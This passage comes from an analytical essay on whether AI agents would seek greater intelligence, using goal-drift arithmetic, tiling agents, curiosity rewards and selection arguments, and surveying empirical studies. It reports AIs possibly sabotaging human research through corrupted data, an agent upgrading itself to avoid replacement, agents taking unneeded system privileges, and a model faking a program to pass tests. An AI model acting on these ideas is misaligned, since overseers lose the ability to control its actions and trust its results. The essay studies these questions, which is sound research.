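Refusing an upgrade can be risky too. Suppose the planner wants to deliver the parcels itself, and there is a 30 percent chance that the city will replace it unless it upgrades. Its expected result without the upgrade falls from 0.95 to about 0.67. If upgrading to 0.99 would remove the threat, the planner can accept up to a 33 percent chance of drift instead of 4 percent. But if it only wants the parcels to arrive, whoever delivers them, it has no reason to fear an equally good replacement.

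Salib thinks AIs might avoid being forced into upgrades because they could cooperate more easily than people can. They might show each other their code, and an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do. The first AI able to improve itself would have no rival AIs to worry about. He suggests that a few such AIs might sabotage human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs, to stop people from building anything more capable. Another reason for them to do this is that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

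A single careless agent could make an agreement like this fail. If 50 AIs can improve themselves and each independently has a 5 percent chance of not caring whether its goals survive, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one doesn't care. That AI may improve itself first and outcompete the others. So Salib's argument could be right about most AIs, and self-improvement could still happen. An AI that cares about its goals might also improve itself because it underestimates the chance that they will drift.

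Others hope AIs will refuse to help with such research even when people ask them to. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that people are bad at coordinating a halt and that AI systems may have different abilities or incentives. This proposal about what AIs should do isn't evidence that they will do it. Refusal might also have little effect for now, since people can continue the research without an AI that is too weak to do it alone.

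### Trusting a smarter successor

To use the inequality, an agent has to estimate the probability of drift, which is difficult if the new version will be more intelligent. If the agent could predict every decision the new version would make, it could already make those decisions itself. The LessWrong page *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs you can't predict, particularly one very similar to your own. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves, so they could be confident that it would try to win.

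Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a strict version of the problem in 2013. They called agents that approve successors like themselves "tiling" agents, since each one fits the next like tiles on a floor. Suppose the planner does something only if it can prove that the action is safe, and the new version will follow the same rule. The planner can't check every future proof, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the new version proves is true. As *Tiling Agents* explains, Löb's theorem gets in the way. For any formal system T that is strong enough to reason about its own proofs,

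if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P

If T could prove this guarantee for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including that 2 + 2 = 5. A consistent system can't prove the guarantee for itself, or for a successor that uses the same system. The planner could trust a successor with slightly weaker logic, but then each generation would need weaker logic than the last. The problem also arises without upgrades. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* asks why an agent that can't trust its own reasoning should believe that its continued existence is valuable.

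MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions. Abram Demski, who has continued this research, writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because he thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough. Some existing results assume that a computation can look ahead to the output of any other computation, including itself. This avoids the hard part of the problem, because an agent could then predict its successor in detail. There is also a result for agents with realistic computing power, but it is limited. Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still working on the problem, and thought the theory was far from offering practical advice that wasn't obvious. In his current project, described in MATS's *Abram Demski*, he studies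 when an idealized reasoner representing human scientific progress should trust another representing AI.

An agent that can accept a 4 percent chance of drift could rely on tests and its experience with earlier upgrades instead of a proof, as people do with new software. But if it wants to make 1,000 changes to itself and keep the total risk below 4 percent, each change can have only about a 1 in 24,500 chance of causing drift, which would be hard to establish with ordinary testing.

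*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that theorems about preserving goals apply to idealized agents under specific conditions, and that experiments have found alignment can shift over a limited number of updates. If an upgrade changes how the agent chooses later upgrades, any earlier guarantee has to be checked again. Nobody yet knows how well the goals of systems based on language models would survive a long series of such changes.

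In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes letting a program modify itself only if each change comes with a proof that it preserves certain properties. She thinks progress in software verification and language models makes this worth trying. The delivery planner could perhaps prove that its upgraded version would never send one van to two places at once. To prove that the upgrade preserves its goal, it would first need an exact definition of the goal, including whether a parcel left with a neighbour at five to six counts as delivered on time.

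## Could an agent want intelligence for its own sake?

A delivery planner that wants only punctual parcels has less reason to improve itself as its deliveries get closer to the best possible. A planner that also wants intelligence for its own sake still has a reason to improve itself. Its utility, as before, is D + wI, the value of its deliveries plus w times its intelligence. If D is 95 and can't exceed 100, better deliveries can add at most 5, but wI can keep rising as long as the planner can become more intelligent.

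An upgrade that leaves the deliveries as they are is worth having if

w × (increase in I) > K

where K is whatever the planner gives up for it. If w is 0.6, an upgrade that adds 10 points of intelligence is worth 6, so the planner should buy it even at the expense of deliveries worth 5. Having solved its problems gives this planner no reason to stop. Rising prices might. If the first 10-point upgrade costs 1 and each later one costs twice as much as the one before, the planner should buy three and refuse the fourth, which costs 8.

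Many philosophers have thought that knowledge or understanding is good in itself. Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that contemplation is the best human activity, partly because people love it for its own sake and gain nothing else from it. W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagines two universes with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, but people in one understand the laws of nature far better. He thinks nobody could doubt that this universe is better. Thomas Hurka (1993), in *Perfectionism*, adds that a general principle that explains many things is more worth knowing than an isolated fact.

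These are claims about what is good, so they don't predict what any agent will want. Even if Ross is right, a planner with w at zero will still refuse a useless upgrade. Convincing the planner that Ross is right might not change that. Bostrom points to David Hume's view that beliefs, even about what is good, can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, the planner would have to want to promote what is good before Ross's argument could affect its behaviour.

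Knowledge also isn't the same as intelligence. The people in Ross's better universe might be slow thinkers who inherited a good library.

### Building curiosity into an agent

A designer who wants an agent to value its own intelligence has to decide how to measure that intelligence. Researchers have mostly rewarded agents for things that are easier to define, such as surprise, learning, control or knowledge.

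The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began designing curious programs around 1990. In an early design, the program earned a reward wherever its model of the world predicted badly, which sent it to places where it had something to learn. But a program like this can get stuck watching random noise, which it will never learn to predict. Schmidhuber therefore switched to rewarding improvement. In his *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), an agent earns a reward when it finds a shorter description of everything it has observed so far:

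reward = C(before) − C(after)

Here C is the length of the description in bits, before and after the agent learns something. Suppose the planner needs 1,000 bits to record when a drawbridge opened last year. Then it notices that the bridge opens at high tide, so it replaces the record with a 200-bit tide table and earns 800. After that, it earns nothing by watching the bridge because it has nothing more to learn from it. It also earns nothing from noise, because noise has no shorter description.

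This comes close to rewarding intelligence, since prediction is one of the skills in Bostrom's definition. But the formula rewards the agent for getting better at prediction, not for being good at it. If the formula counted only gains, the planner could forget the tide table, rediscover it and earn another 800. If it also counts losses, forgetting the table subtracts 800, which cancels the gain from rediscovering it.

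Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, went back to rewarding bad predictions but tried to filter out the noise. Their example of noise is leaves moving in a breeze. One part of their program looks at two successive views of the world and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do this well, it only has to represent the features that the agent's actions can affect, so it has no reason to represent the leaves. Another part predicts what those features will be after the next action, and the reward is proportional to the squared error:

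reward ∝ ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

With no other reward, the agent learned to get through more than 30 percent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It also learned to kill and dodge enemies, because an agent that dies early never sees the rest of the level.

The filter fails if the agent controls the source of the noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent a button that changed the channel at random. The agent took much longer to learn its way through the maze.

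An agent that wanted only to be surprised would have a reason not to become more intelligent. The better it predicts, the smaller its errors and the lower its reward. In the experiments, the agent can't act on this reason, because the training program improves its predictions whether or not that increases its reward.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed rewarding control instead, in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information that its next few actions can carry to its own later sensor readings. When every action has a certain result, it is

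empowerment = log₂(number of different results the agent can bring about and detect)

The robot on the long street can reach 21 places in ten turns, so its empowerment is about 4.4 bits. With its back to a wall, it can reach only 11, and its empowerment falls to about 3.5 bits. Swapping its legs for a motor that moves five metres at a time doesn't change its empowerment on the open street, because it can still reach 21 places, although they are farther apart.

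Empowerment is closer to capability than to intelligence. The definition already assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of its actions, so becoming better at choosing among them can't raise its empowerment. Only an upgrade that let it do or detect something new could. An agent that wanted only empowerment would also plan deliveries poorly. It would keep every van fuelled, empty and in a central location, because a van that has set off for the suburbs can reach fewer places.

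Laurent Orseau's agents want knowledge. He described the first ones in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), which assumes a world without chance. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) extended the idea to worlds with random events, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. Their agent begins with a list of theories about how the world works and a probability for each. It then chooses the actions that it expects to shift those probabilities the most, where the size of a shift is

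Σ new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability)

summed over all the theories. They proved that it eventually learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. It ignores noise, because watching a coin that every theory treats as fair doesn't favour one theory over another.

Such an agent values a traffic report differently than the delivery planner does. If there is a 90 percent chance that a bridge is open, an accurate report is worth about 0.47 bits to the knowledge-seeker, but at 99 percent it is worth only about 0.08 bits. The planner carrying vaccines was willing to give up a great deal for the report at 99 percent, because a wrong guess would have ruined the vaccines. The knowledge-seeker doesn't care about the vaccines, but it would listen to the report even if it had no van to send.

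A knowledge-seeker can finish its work. If it starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, it can't expect to gain more than 10 bits in total, however long it runs. Once it is sure which theory is true, it has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Orseau's agents also have no use for greater intelligence, because they have unlimited computing power and already reason perfectly. A real knowledge-seeker would have limited computing power, so it would want intelligence as a means to knowledge, much as the planner wants it as a means to delivering parcels on time.

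A designer could try to reward intelligence directly. Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a formula that averages an agent's success over every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can calculate this average exactly, so the designer would have to use a test instead. If the test is a set of 1,000 puzzles, the planner can get full marks by storing the answers. An agent built to want intelligence might therefore want a high score instead, which it could get without becoming better at planning.

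### When a means becomes an end

An agent might also come to want intelligence without any designer intending it. The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that people often go on wanting something after their original reason has gone. For example, a student may take a subject because the college requires it and become absorbed in it for life. A man who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after becoming a rich banker. Allport thought the old motive explains how the new one began but no longer keeps it going.

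It's hard to be certain about any single case. The banker may miss his old friends, or the respect he had on board. To find out whether he wants the sea for its own sake, we would have to offer him a voyage that gave him nothing else he cared about.

Training can have a similar effect on an AI. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, describes the agent that collected far more keys than it needed to open chests. It also describes an agent that learned to fetch a coin that always lay at the far end of a level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It made this mistake less often if even a small share of its training levels had the coin in a random place.

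These agents seem to have learned the wrong goal because the right and wrong goals led to the same behaviour throughout training. An agent that did better every time it became more capable could learn to want capability in the same way. This is less likely for a planner that already solves 95 kinds of problem, because many upgrades would not help it. If its training includes enough useless upgrades, they should have the same effect as putting the coins in random places, and the planner can learn to want only the upgrades that help.

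It is also harder for the planner to learn to want intelligence than to want keys, because it can see keys on the screen but has no measure of its own intelligence. Training seems more likely to make it want something observable that usually comes with better results, such as computing power.

### Land's case against orthogonality

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that all real ends began as means. He disputes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In the central passage of his essay "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land claims that Omohundro's drives, such as efficiency and resource acquisition, "exhaust the domain of real purposes", because nature has never produced a final goal "except through hypertrophy [overgrowth] of an instrumental value".

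Pollack finds the sentence about nature plausible. He thinks that if there is nothing beyond nature, love, loyalty and justice appeal to us only because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But he doesn't think Land can know that there is nothing beyond nature. Even if there is nothing, Pollack considers himself free to choose whatever goals he likes, such as loving his neighbour.

Even if every final goal began as a means, that explains only where goals come from. People like sweet things because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but they now want the sweetness itself, and many drink diet cola, which provides almost no energy. Other people devote their lives to chess. A means can become many different ends, and Land's sentence about nature gives us no reason to expect that end to be intelligence.

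It's also unclear what Land's drives would consist of without a further goal. Omohundro argued for self-improvement as a way for a system to meet its goals. If the system has no goals, nothing counts as an improvement. Likewise, a planner can't be efficient without being efficient at something. Land could reply that the drives serve as goals for one another, so that an agent gathers resources to become more intelligent and becomes more intelligent to gather resources. Such an agent is possible, but so are agents that want something else, such as parcels.

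In another essay, Land imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land calls the desire to take it the "will-to-think". He argues that refusing is self-defeating, because Gandhi has nothing better than intelligence for working out what is right. Critics object that Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out which changes to his values he would welcome.

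The pill illustrates how wanting intelligence as an end changes an agent's attitude to goal drift. The parcel planner has reason to avoid drift because a planner with other goals would deliver fewer parcels. A planner that wants a more intelligent planner to exist, whatever that planner's goals, has much less reason to avoid it. Suppose it now scores 0.95 by its own standard, and an upgrade would raise that to 0.99 with its goals intact or 0.97 with its goals changed. It should accept the upgrade however likely drift is. So Land is right that some agents would take the pill without hesitation, but they are the ones that already valued intelligence above almost everything else.

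### Would selection favour agents that want intelligence?

The April 2026 LessWrong post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops Land's view into a prediction about competition. It argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals involve intelligence and keeping options open have a "systematic Darwinian advantage", so over time the winners would be agents that have intelligence as a goal. The post accepts that intelligent agents needn't share human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. But it argues that we shouldn't expect an agent that keeps rethinking and improving itself to stay devoted to a narrow goal it happened to pick up in training.

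One argument that an agent could want intelligence for its own sake is that intelligence is useful almost everywhere. Unlike a claw or a shell, which helps an animal in one kind of environment, intelligence helps it adapt to new ones. The other argument is that a narrow goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximizer has to keep using the idea of a paperclip while its understanding of the world changes completely, and keep wanting paperclips even after it learns that it wants them only because of an accident of training. It also has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive, while holding off rivals without these constraints.

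Some critics reply that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents someone could build, not which would win a competition. Even its strong form, in which Yudkowsky says there is "no extra difficulty or complication" beyond that of the goal itself, doesn't claim that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition. This seems correct, so the post could be right without refuting the thesis. But the post's prediction still matters, because an agent's own reasons for stopping would make little difference if the agents that stopped kept losing.

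Even a small disadvantage could be decisive if the competition lasted long enough. Suppose two planners compete for cities and reinvest everything they earn. One wants intelligence for its own sake and grows by 10 percent a year. The other wants parcels delivered, and keeping track of what counts as a parcel slows its growth to 9 percent. If they start out equal, the first will be about 1.6 times as large after 50 years and about 96 times as large after 500.

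One objection is that the parcel planner can pursue intelligence just as hard as its rival. If it wants to deliver as many parcels as possible over the whole future, it can spend 500 years becoming more capable and deliver them afterwards. The post replies that this only shows an agent can pursue intelligence without wanting it as an end, and that the agent's motives still have to survive centuries of reflection and new discoveries. So the disagreement is about how hard it is to keep a goal, which the post doesn't measure.

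Wanting intelligence as an end can also put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. The planner with w at 0.6 buys upgrades that don't improve its deliveries, while a rival can spend the same resources on vans. If this slows its growth to 9 percent while the parcel planner grows at 10, the parcel planner is the one that ends up 96 times as large. Competition between these planners rewards growth, so it favours an agent that buys as much intelligence as growth requires and no more, whatever the agent wants the growth for.

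### How hard is it to keep a narrow goal?

Whether the paperclip maximizer has a real handicap depends partly on what happens to its goal when it learns that its ontology, its picture of what exists, is wrong. An agent that learns physics may find that its theories describe fields and particles but not paperclips. To keep its goal, it has to work out which arrangements of particles count as paperclips.

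People often manage this without trouble. Physics students learn that tables are mostly empty space and still eat dinner at them. But some discoveries change what people want. Someone who stops believing in God may also stop wanting to be a priest. And a physics course doesn't make anyone vastly more intelligent, so the students' example is weak evidence about an agent that has become a thousand times more capable.

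The computation needed to translate a goal may also matter less as an agent grows. If the maximizer needs a whole data centre to decide what counts as a paperclip, that takes up half of its data centres when it owns two, but a negligible share when it owns a million. "Intelligence" needs translating as well, though the post counts this burden only against agents with narrow goals. An agent that wants to be more intelligent has to decide whether a faster mind counts, or a mind that is better at proofs but worse at conversation, and its answers may change as it learns more.

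Finding out that a goal arose by accident doesn't have to weaken it. People can learn why evolution gave them a sweet tooth and still enjoy cake. An agent that wants paperclips would get fewer of them if it changed its goal, however it came to have that goal. The post is more convincing about real neural networks, which aren't strict maximizers and may not protect their goals as carefully, but if their goals drift, they could drift in many directions.

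The post offers human history as weak evidence for one direction. Evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants now map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. An alien who saw the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't guess that its builders evolved to gather calories and find mates. This history shows that an old desire can lead to very new activities, but not that intelligence is becoming humanity's main goal. People spend many times as much on chocolate as on CERN, which runs the collider and has an annual budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs.

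Some defenders of the argument also see curiosity increasing from mosquitoes to rats, chimpanzees and humans. But animals that can learn a lot have more to gain from exploring, so we would expect this trend even if evolution favoured curiosity only as a means to survival. An AI's developers can give it the facts it needs without making it curious.

To its credit, the post lists what would count against it:

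- More capable models keep their literal training goals perfectly when their understanding of the world changes a great deal.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited and don't drift towards keeping more options open.
- In complex environments, agents that aim at intelligence regularly lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AIs.
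- One agent secures a narrow goal permanently before competition can have any effect.

The third of these would be the most informative, because it compares the two kinds of agent directly. The first is very hard to satisfy, since a model could change its goals slightly without moving any closer to wanting intelligence. The list also omits an important possibility: goals might change a lot but in no particular direction. That would count against a paperclip maximizer keeping its goal, and equally against goals converging on intelligence. One reader who agreed with part of the argument still had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on.

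### Ants and other simple winners

Another reader objected that ants have been enormously successful without being very intelligent, and are well suited to their surroundings even though evolution changes them slowly. Simple software agents could replicate using very few resources and copy useful tricks from competitors much more reliably than DNA allows. Huge numbers of fast, varied agents might then beat a few very intelligent ones.

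The reply in the discussion was that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. The second claim may be too confident. In 1957 the US Congress funded a campaign to eradicate imported fire ants from the South, and the ants now occupy far more territory than they did then. Their spread hasn't threatened human control of the country, though. Ants are evidence that simple agents can thrive under selection, but not that they would beat intelligent agents at everything.

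Intelligence also uses up resources. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. Natural selection tends to remove an organ that uses more energy than it helps the animal gain, and most species have survived without anything like a human brain. Where greater intelligence opened up new sources of energy, as it did for humans, it brought in much more energy than it used. If no new sources remain, the most competitive agent may be one only just intelligent enough to exploit the existing ones.

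Some critics imagine an extreme case in which simple space probes do nothing but copy themselves and consume whatever they reach. More intelligent agents might stop them with better strategy, and successful groups might include both clever planners and simple machines. For example, a firm with one good planner and a thousand ordinary vans would probably beat one with a thousand good planners and one van.

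### What if one agent wins?

Selection requires competitors, so an agent that defeated all its rivals, or got so far ahead that nobody could challenge it, could keep whatever goal it had. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would only have to win once to keep its goal without further competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats the possibility of a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the top, as the strongest objection to its argument.

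The post's reply is that a singleton still has hard problems to solve. It has to repair itself, watch for new threats, manage everything it owns and keep its descendants from turning against it. Defenders of the argument add that Rome and the British Empire each dominated much of its world and then declined, while its former parts went on competing.

But the comparison with empires is weak, because empires had outside rivals and consisted of millions of people with goals of their own. A program that can make exact copies of itself might have neither problem. And a singleton that uses intelligence to guard its paperclips wants intelligence as a means. Suppose the delivery planner had won every city's contracts permanently and needed to check each night that no rival had appeared. It would want enough intelligence to do this reliably, and further gains would be worth less and less, as they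 were for the agent that kept checking its 32 paperclips.

Timing therefore matters a great deal. In the example of the two planners, a handicap of one percentage point made very little difference in the first few decades. If a planner with a narrow goal could secure permanent control within 20 years, its rival would have gained almost no advantage by then.

### Winning and being good

Winning a competition doesn't make an agent better. People accidentally brought the brown tree snake to Guam in the 1940s, where it thrived and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, leaving Guam worse off. Even if competition turns out to favour intelligence, we would still have to ask whether a world full of it is worth wanting.

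Some people hope for that world anyway. *Paperclips can't fight back* quotes Ray Kurzweil's prediction that matter throughout the universe will turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", which he regards as the universe's destiny. Land also welcomes a future in which intelligence keeps increasing, even if human concerns, which he calls "monkey business", are left behind. Pollack disagrees with Land and sides with human concerns.

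The April 2026 post is more careful on this point. It doesn't claim that the winners would treat humans well, and it says that human values in their present form could easily disappear. But it argues that something valuable would probably remain, because a more intelligent civilization might have its own understanding and beauty. That is possible, and Ross would presumably count the understanding as good, but it doesn't follow from the argument about selection. If competition happened to favour simple self-copying probes, the same reasoning would predict a universe full of probes, and hardly anyone would call that good just because the probes had won.

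### Between fixed goals and a single goal

The researcher Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and Land's "diagonal" view, in which agents want increasingly similar things as they become more intelligent. Her obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without making all agents' goals the same. The April 2026 post cites her thesis in support, but goes further than Taylor by predicting which goal agents will end up with.

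Taylor's main point is that an agent's mind may not divide neatly into beliefs, which change as it learns, and values, which don't. One reason is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices. Suppose one planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance of snow and counts a parcel delivered in snow as worth six ordinary ones. Another thinks the chance is 50 percent and counts such a parcel as worth one and a half. When they decide how to prepare, both give snow and dry weather a weight of

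0.2 × 6 : 0.8 × 1 = 0.5 × 1.5 : 0.5 × 1 = 3 : 2

so they make the same preparations. Over a whole winter, both planners could learn how often it really snows, and their choices would then come apart. But some questions can never be settled by evidence, and there it may be impossible to say whether two agents disagree about the facts or about what matters.

Another reason is that learning can force an agent to make a choice its old goal doesn't cover. Suppose the delivery planner discovers that half its parcels contain plastic parts that customers could print at home. It now has to decide whether emailing them the designs counts as delivering the parcels. One planner might decide that it does, because the customers get what they ordered. Another, equally intelligent, might decide that a parcel has to arrive in a van. Both started with the same goal and learned the same facts, but they now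 want different things. As Land would expect, their goals changed because they understood more, but the goals didn't converge, and neither planner came closer to wanting intelligence for its own sake.

A defender of orthogonality could say that the two planners had slightly different goals all along, and that the discovery only revealed the difference. That may be true in some cases, but it would be hard to defend if, before the discovery, nothing in either planner determined what it would decide about the designs.

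Taylor's rough guess is that the truth lies fairly close to Land's diagonal, although she admits it's unclear what such a guess would measure. Her arguments seem to provide much better support for the weaker claim that goals can change as an agent becomes more intelligent. They don't establish how much goals would change, or whether most would change in the same direction.

The delivery planner's w might therefore change. A planner with w at zero could redesign itself several times and come to value understanding traffic for its own sake, because it never had an exact rule for separating that from delivering parcels. If a planner began with a high w, its w could fall if it decided that it had really liked intelligence because it solved people's problems.

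## Do today's AI systems try to become more capable?

We could choose the delivery planner's w because we invented the planner. With a real AI system, we have to infer from its behaviour whether it wants to become more capable, and different motives can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose the planner writes itself a faster route-finding program. The city may have told it to, or it may have needed the program to finish that morning's routes. It may have worked out on its own that a faster program would be useful later. Or it may want to be a better planner whether or not any parcel arrives sooner. The table shows which observations would distinguish these reasons.

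| What the system is doing | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Improving AI because someone told it to | A person assigned the work, and the system stops when the assignment ends |
| Seeking information or computing power for a task | It looks for more when the task needs it, and stops once the task is done |
| Seeking to become more capable without being asked | It improves itself or its tools when neither its task nor its instructions call for it |
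| Wanting capability for its own sake | It gives up something else it values for an upgrade that it knows will improve nothing else |

To find out whether an agent that improves itself without being asked also wants capability as an end, we again need to test whether it would choose an upgrade that wouldn't help it achieve its other goals.

### Improving AI on request

AI systems already do a lot of work on AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models as raters, and people supervised the work. In June, it had said that Claude writes about 80 percent of its code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people now have trouble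 reviewing the code as fast as Claude writes it.

These figures are useful for predicting how fast AI will improve, but they are almost no evidence of whether Claude wants to be more capable, because Anthropic assigned the work. Claude would presumably prepare tax returns if Anthropic assigned those instead. A better test would be whether Claude works harder on research that will improve its successor than on equally difficult research that won't.

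### Taking more than a task needs

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents in a security evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. This looks like seeking information for a task, even if nobody meant the agents to have it.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tests whether agents take more power than their task requires. The study put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them 2,800 maintenance jobs in total. One job was to create a user account that could only read log files. An agent that wanted power might also give itself full control of the machine. This would count as seeking capability, though not intelligence.

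An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 jobs for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed in 40 cases, or 1.4 percent of all jobs. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before correction, the judge flagged models for acquiring unnecessary resources in about 0.9 percent of jobs.

Some of these cases may only have been mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of the jobs still to come, and it sometimes started the next one before it had any instructions. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its high score to hallucination. But the low rates don't seem to result from the judge missing power-seeking. When the researchers told a model to acquire extra privileges and ignore signals to stop, the judge flagged all 40 runs.

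Models sought power in 8.7 percent of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. We would expect this if an agent has less reason to seek more capability when it is already doing well. But an agent also has more opportunities to do something unnecessary in a longer job, and a confused agent will take longer.

Models cheated on the tests about twice as often as they sought power. When GPT-5 mini couldn't build database software, it read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers. An agent that can pass a test by cheating has less reason to get better at the work.

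### Tests of instrumental goals

Researchers can also describe a situation to a language model and check whether its answer includes an instrumental goal that nobody asked it to pursue. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 such tasks covering shutdown evasion, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. None of these categories is about becoming more intelligent, so the benchmark can give only indirect evidence about whether models try to do that.

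*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used it to follow a small language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Late in training, the model practised problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check each answer, and training reinforced whatever led to correct answers. If practice at succeeding were enough to teach a model instrumental goals, we might expect those goals to become steadily more common.

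| Stage of training | Answers with an instrumental goal |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people or models prefer | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of practice on checkable problems | 46.1% |
| At the end | 11.8% |

The rate rose at first and then fell to less than half its starting value. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5 percent after the example answers to 22.4 percent at the end.

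The exact percentages are uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first only about 69 percent of the time on average, and 55 percent at the peak, which is hardly better than chance. Alparslan and colleagues point out that the final model may only have become less likely to express such reasoning. Even so, the result is evidence against the simple idea that the more we train a model to succeed, the more it will talk about gaining power.

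### What models say they would improve

In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve, for every pair of 32 qualities. Honesty won 84 percent of its comparisons, and clarity about the model's own preferences won 80 percent. Pride came last with 10 percent.

The 32 qualities came from psychological questionnaires about how people see themselves, and they didn't include intelligence or speed. The models couldn't choose to become more intelligent, so we can't tell whether they would have. The high rank of self-understanding might suggest that they want to know more about themselves. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, reversed nearly half of their clear choices when Yazan swapped the order of the options, so their preferences probably weren't strong.

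### When nobody sets a goal

There is little direct evidence that AI systems try to become more capable without being asked. The most relevant experiment, Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, could test new versions by talking to them, and could stop at any time.

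In 18 runs, the model was told that it had no assigned goal and that nobody was asking it to improve itself. The models chose to stop in 15 of them. In another 18 runs, the model was told to create a better version of itself, and the models chose to stop in only seven. Most of the other 11 runs continued until they reached a limit, usually 20 versions. Much of the self-improvement therefore seems to have come from the instruction to improve.

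Even without a goal, the models rewrote their prompts at least once in each of the 18 runs. This is weak evidence of unprompted self-improvement, because they had few tools for anything except rewriting prompts. Mentioning self-improvement in the instructions may also suggest it to a model, even if the instructions don't require it.

Claude Opus 4.5 stopped in every run, usually within three versions. It tested each version in about 14 conversations and rejected 72 percent of its drafts. In one run, its stated reason for stopping was that it had found no clear failures left to fix. We might expect an agent with good solutions to behave this way, but the model wrote the tests and graded its own work.

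GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let one of the others continue for 101 versions, and it still didn't stop. But the prompt in that run stayed at about 200 to 300 words, and many of the changes only replaced words, such as "Innovative" with "Pioneering". So a model can keep revising itself for a long time without becoming more capable. We also can't infer from the number of revisions how strongly it is disposed to improve.

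Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents built on six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. The agents had a memory that lasted through ten cycles of activity and could message a human operator. In 18 runs, no agent asked for expanded capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended.

Seven of the agents started projects, such as designing an algorithm inspired by ants. Four ran experiments on themselves, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. One of the project agents built a personal system for managing knowledge, and another set out to build "a rich knowledge base". These two projects could be called modest attempts at cognitive enhancement, but the prompt may have encouraged them, since it described the agents as "designed for continuous exploration" and gave them a database to fill.

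Eighteen runs are also too few to rule out occasional requests for more capability. If agents made such requests in one run out of ten, there would still be a 15 percent chance of seeing none in 18 runs.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 20 models 20 sessions of "free time" with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models did more in each session and covered more topics. The researchers recorded what the models did but didn't test whether they would try to improve themselves. Each session lasted at most ten turns, so a model had little time to benefit from an upgrade.

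### Roles, hints and habits

If an AI did ask for more computing power, there would still be at least three explanations that don't require it to want capability.

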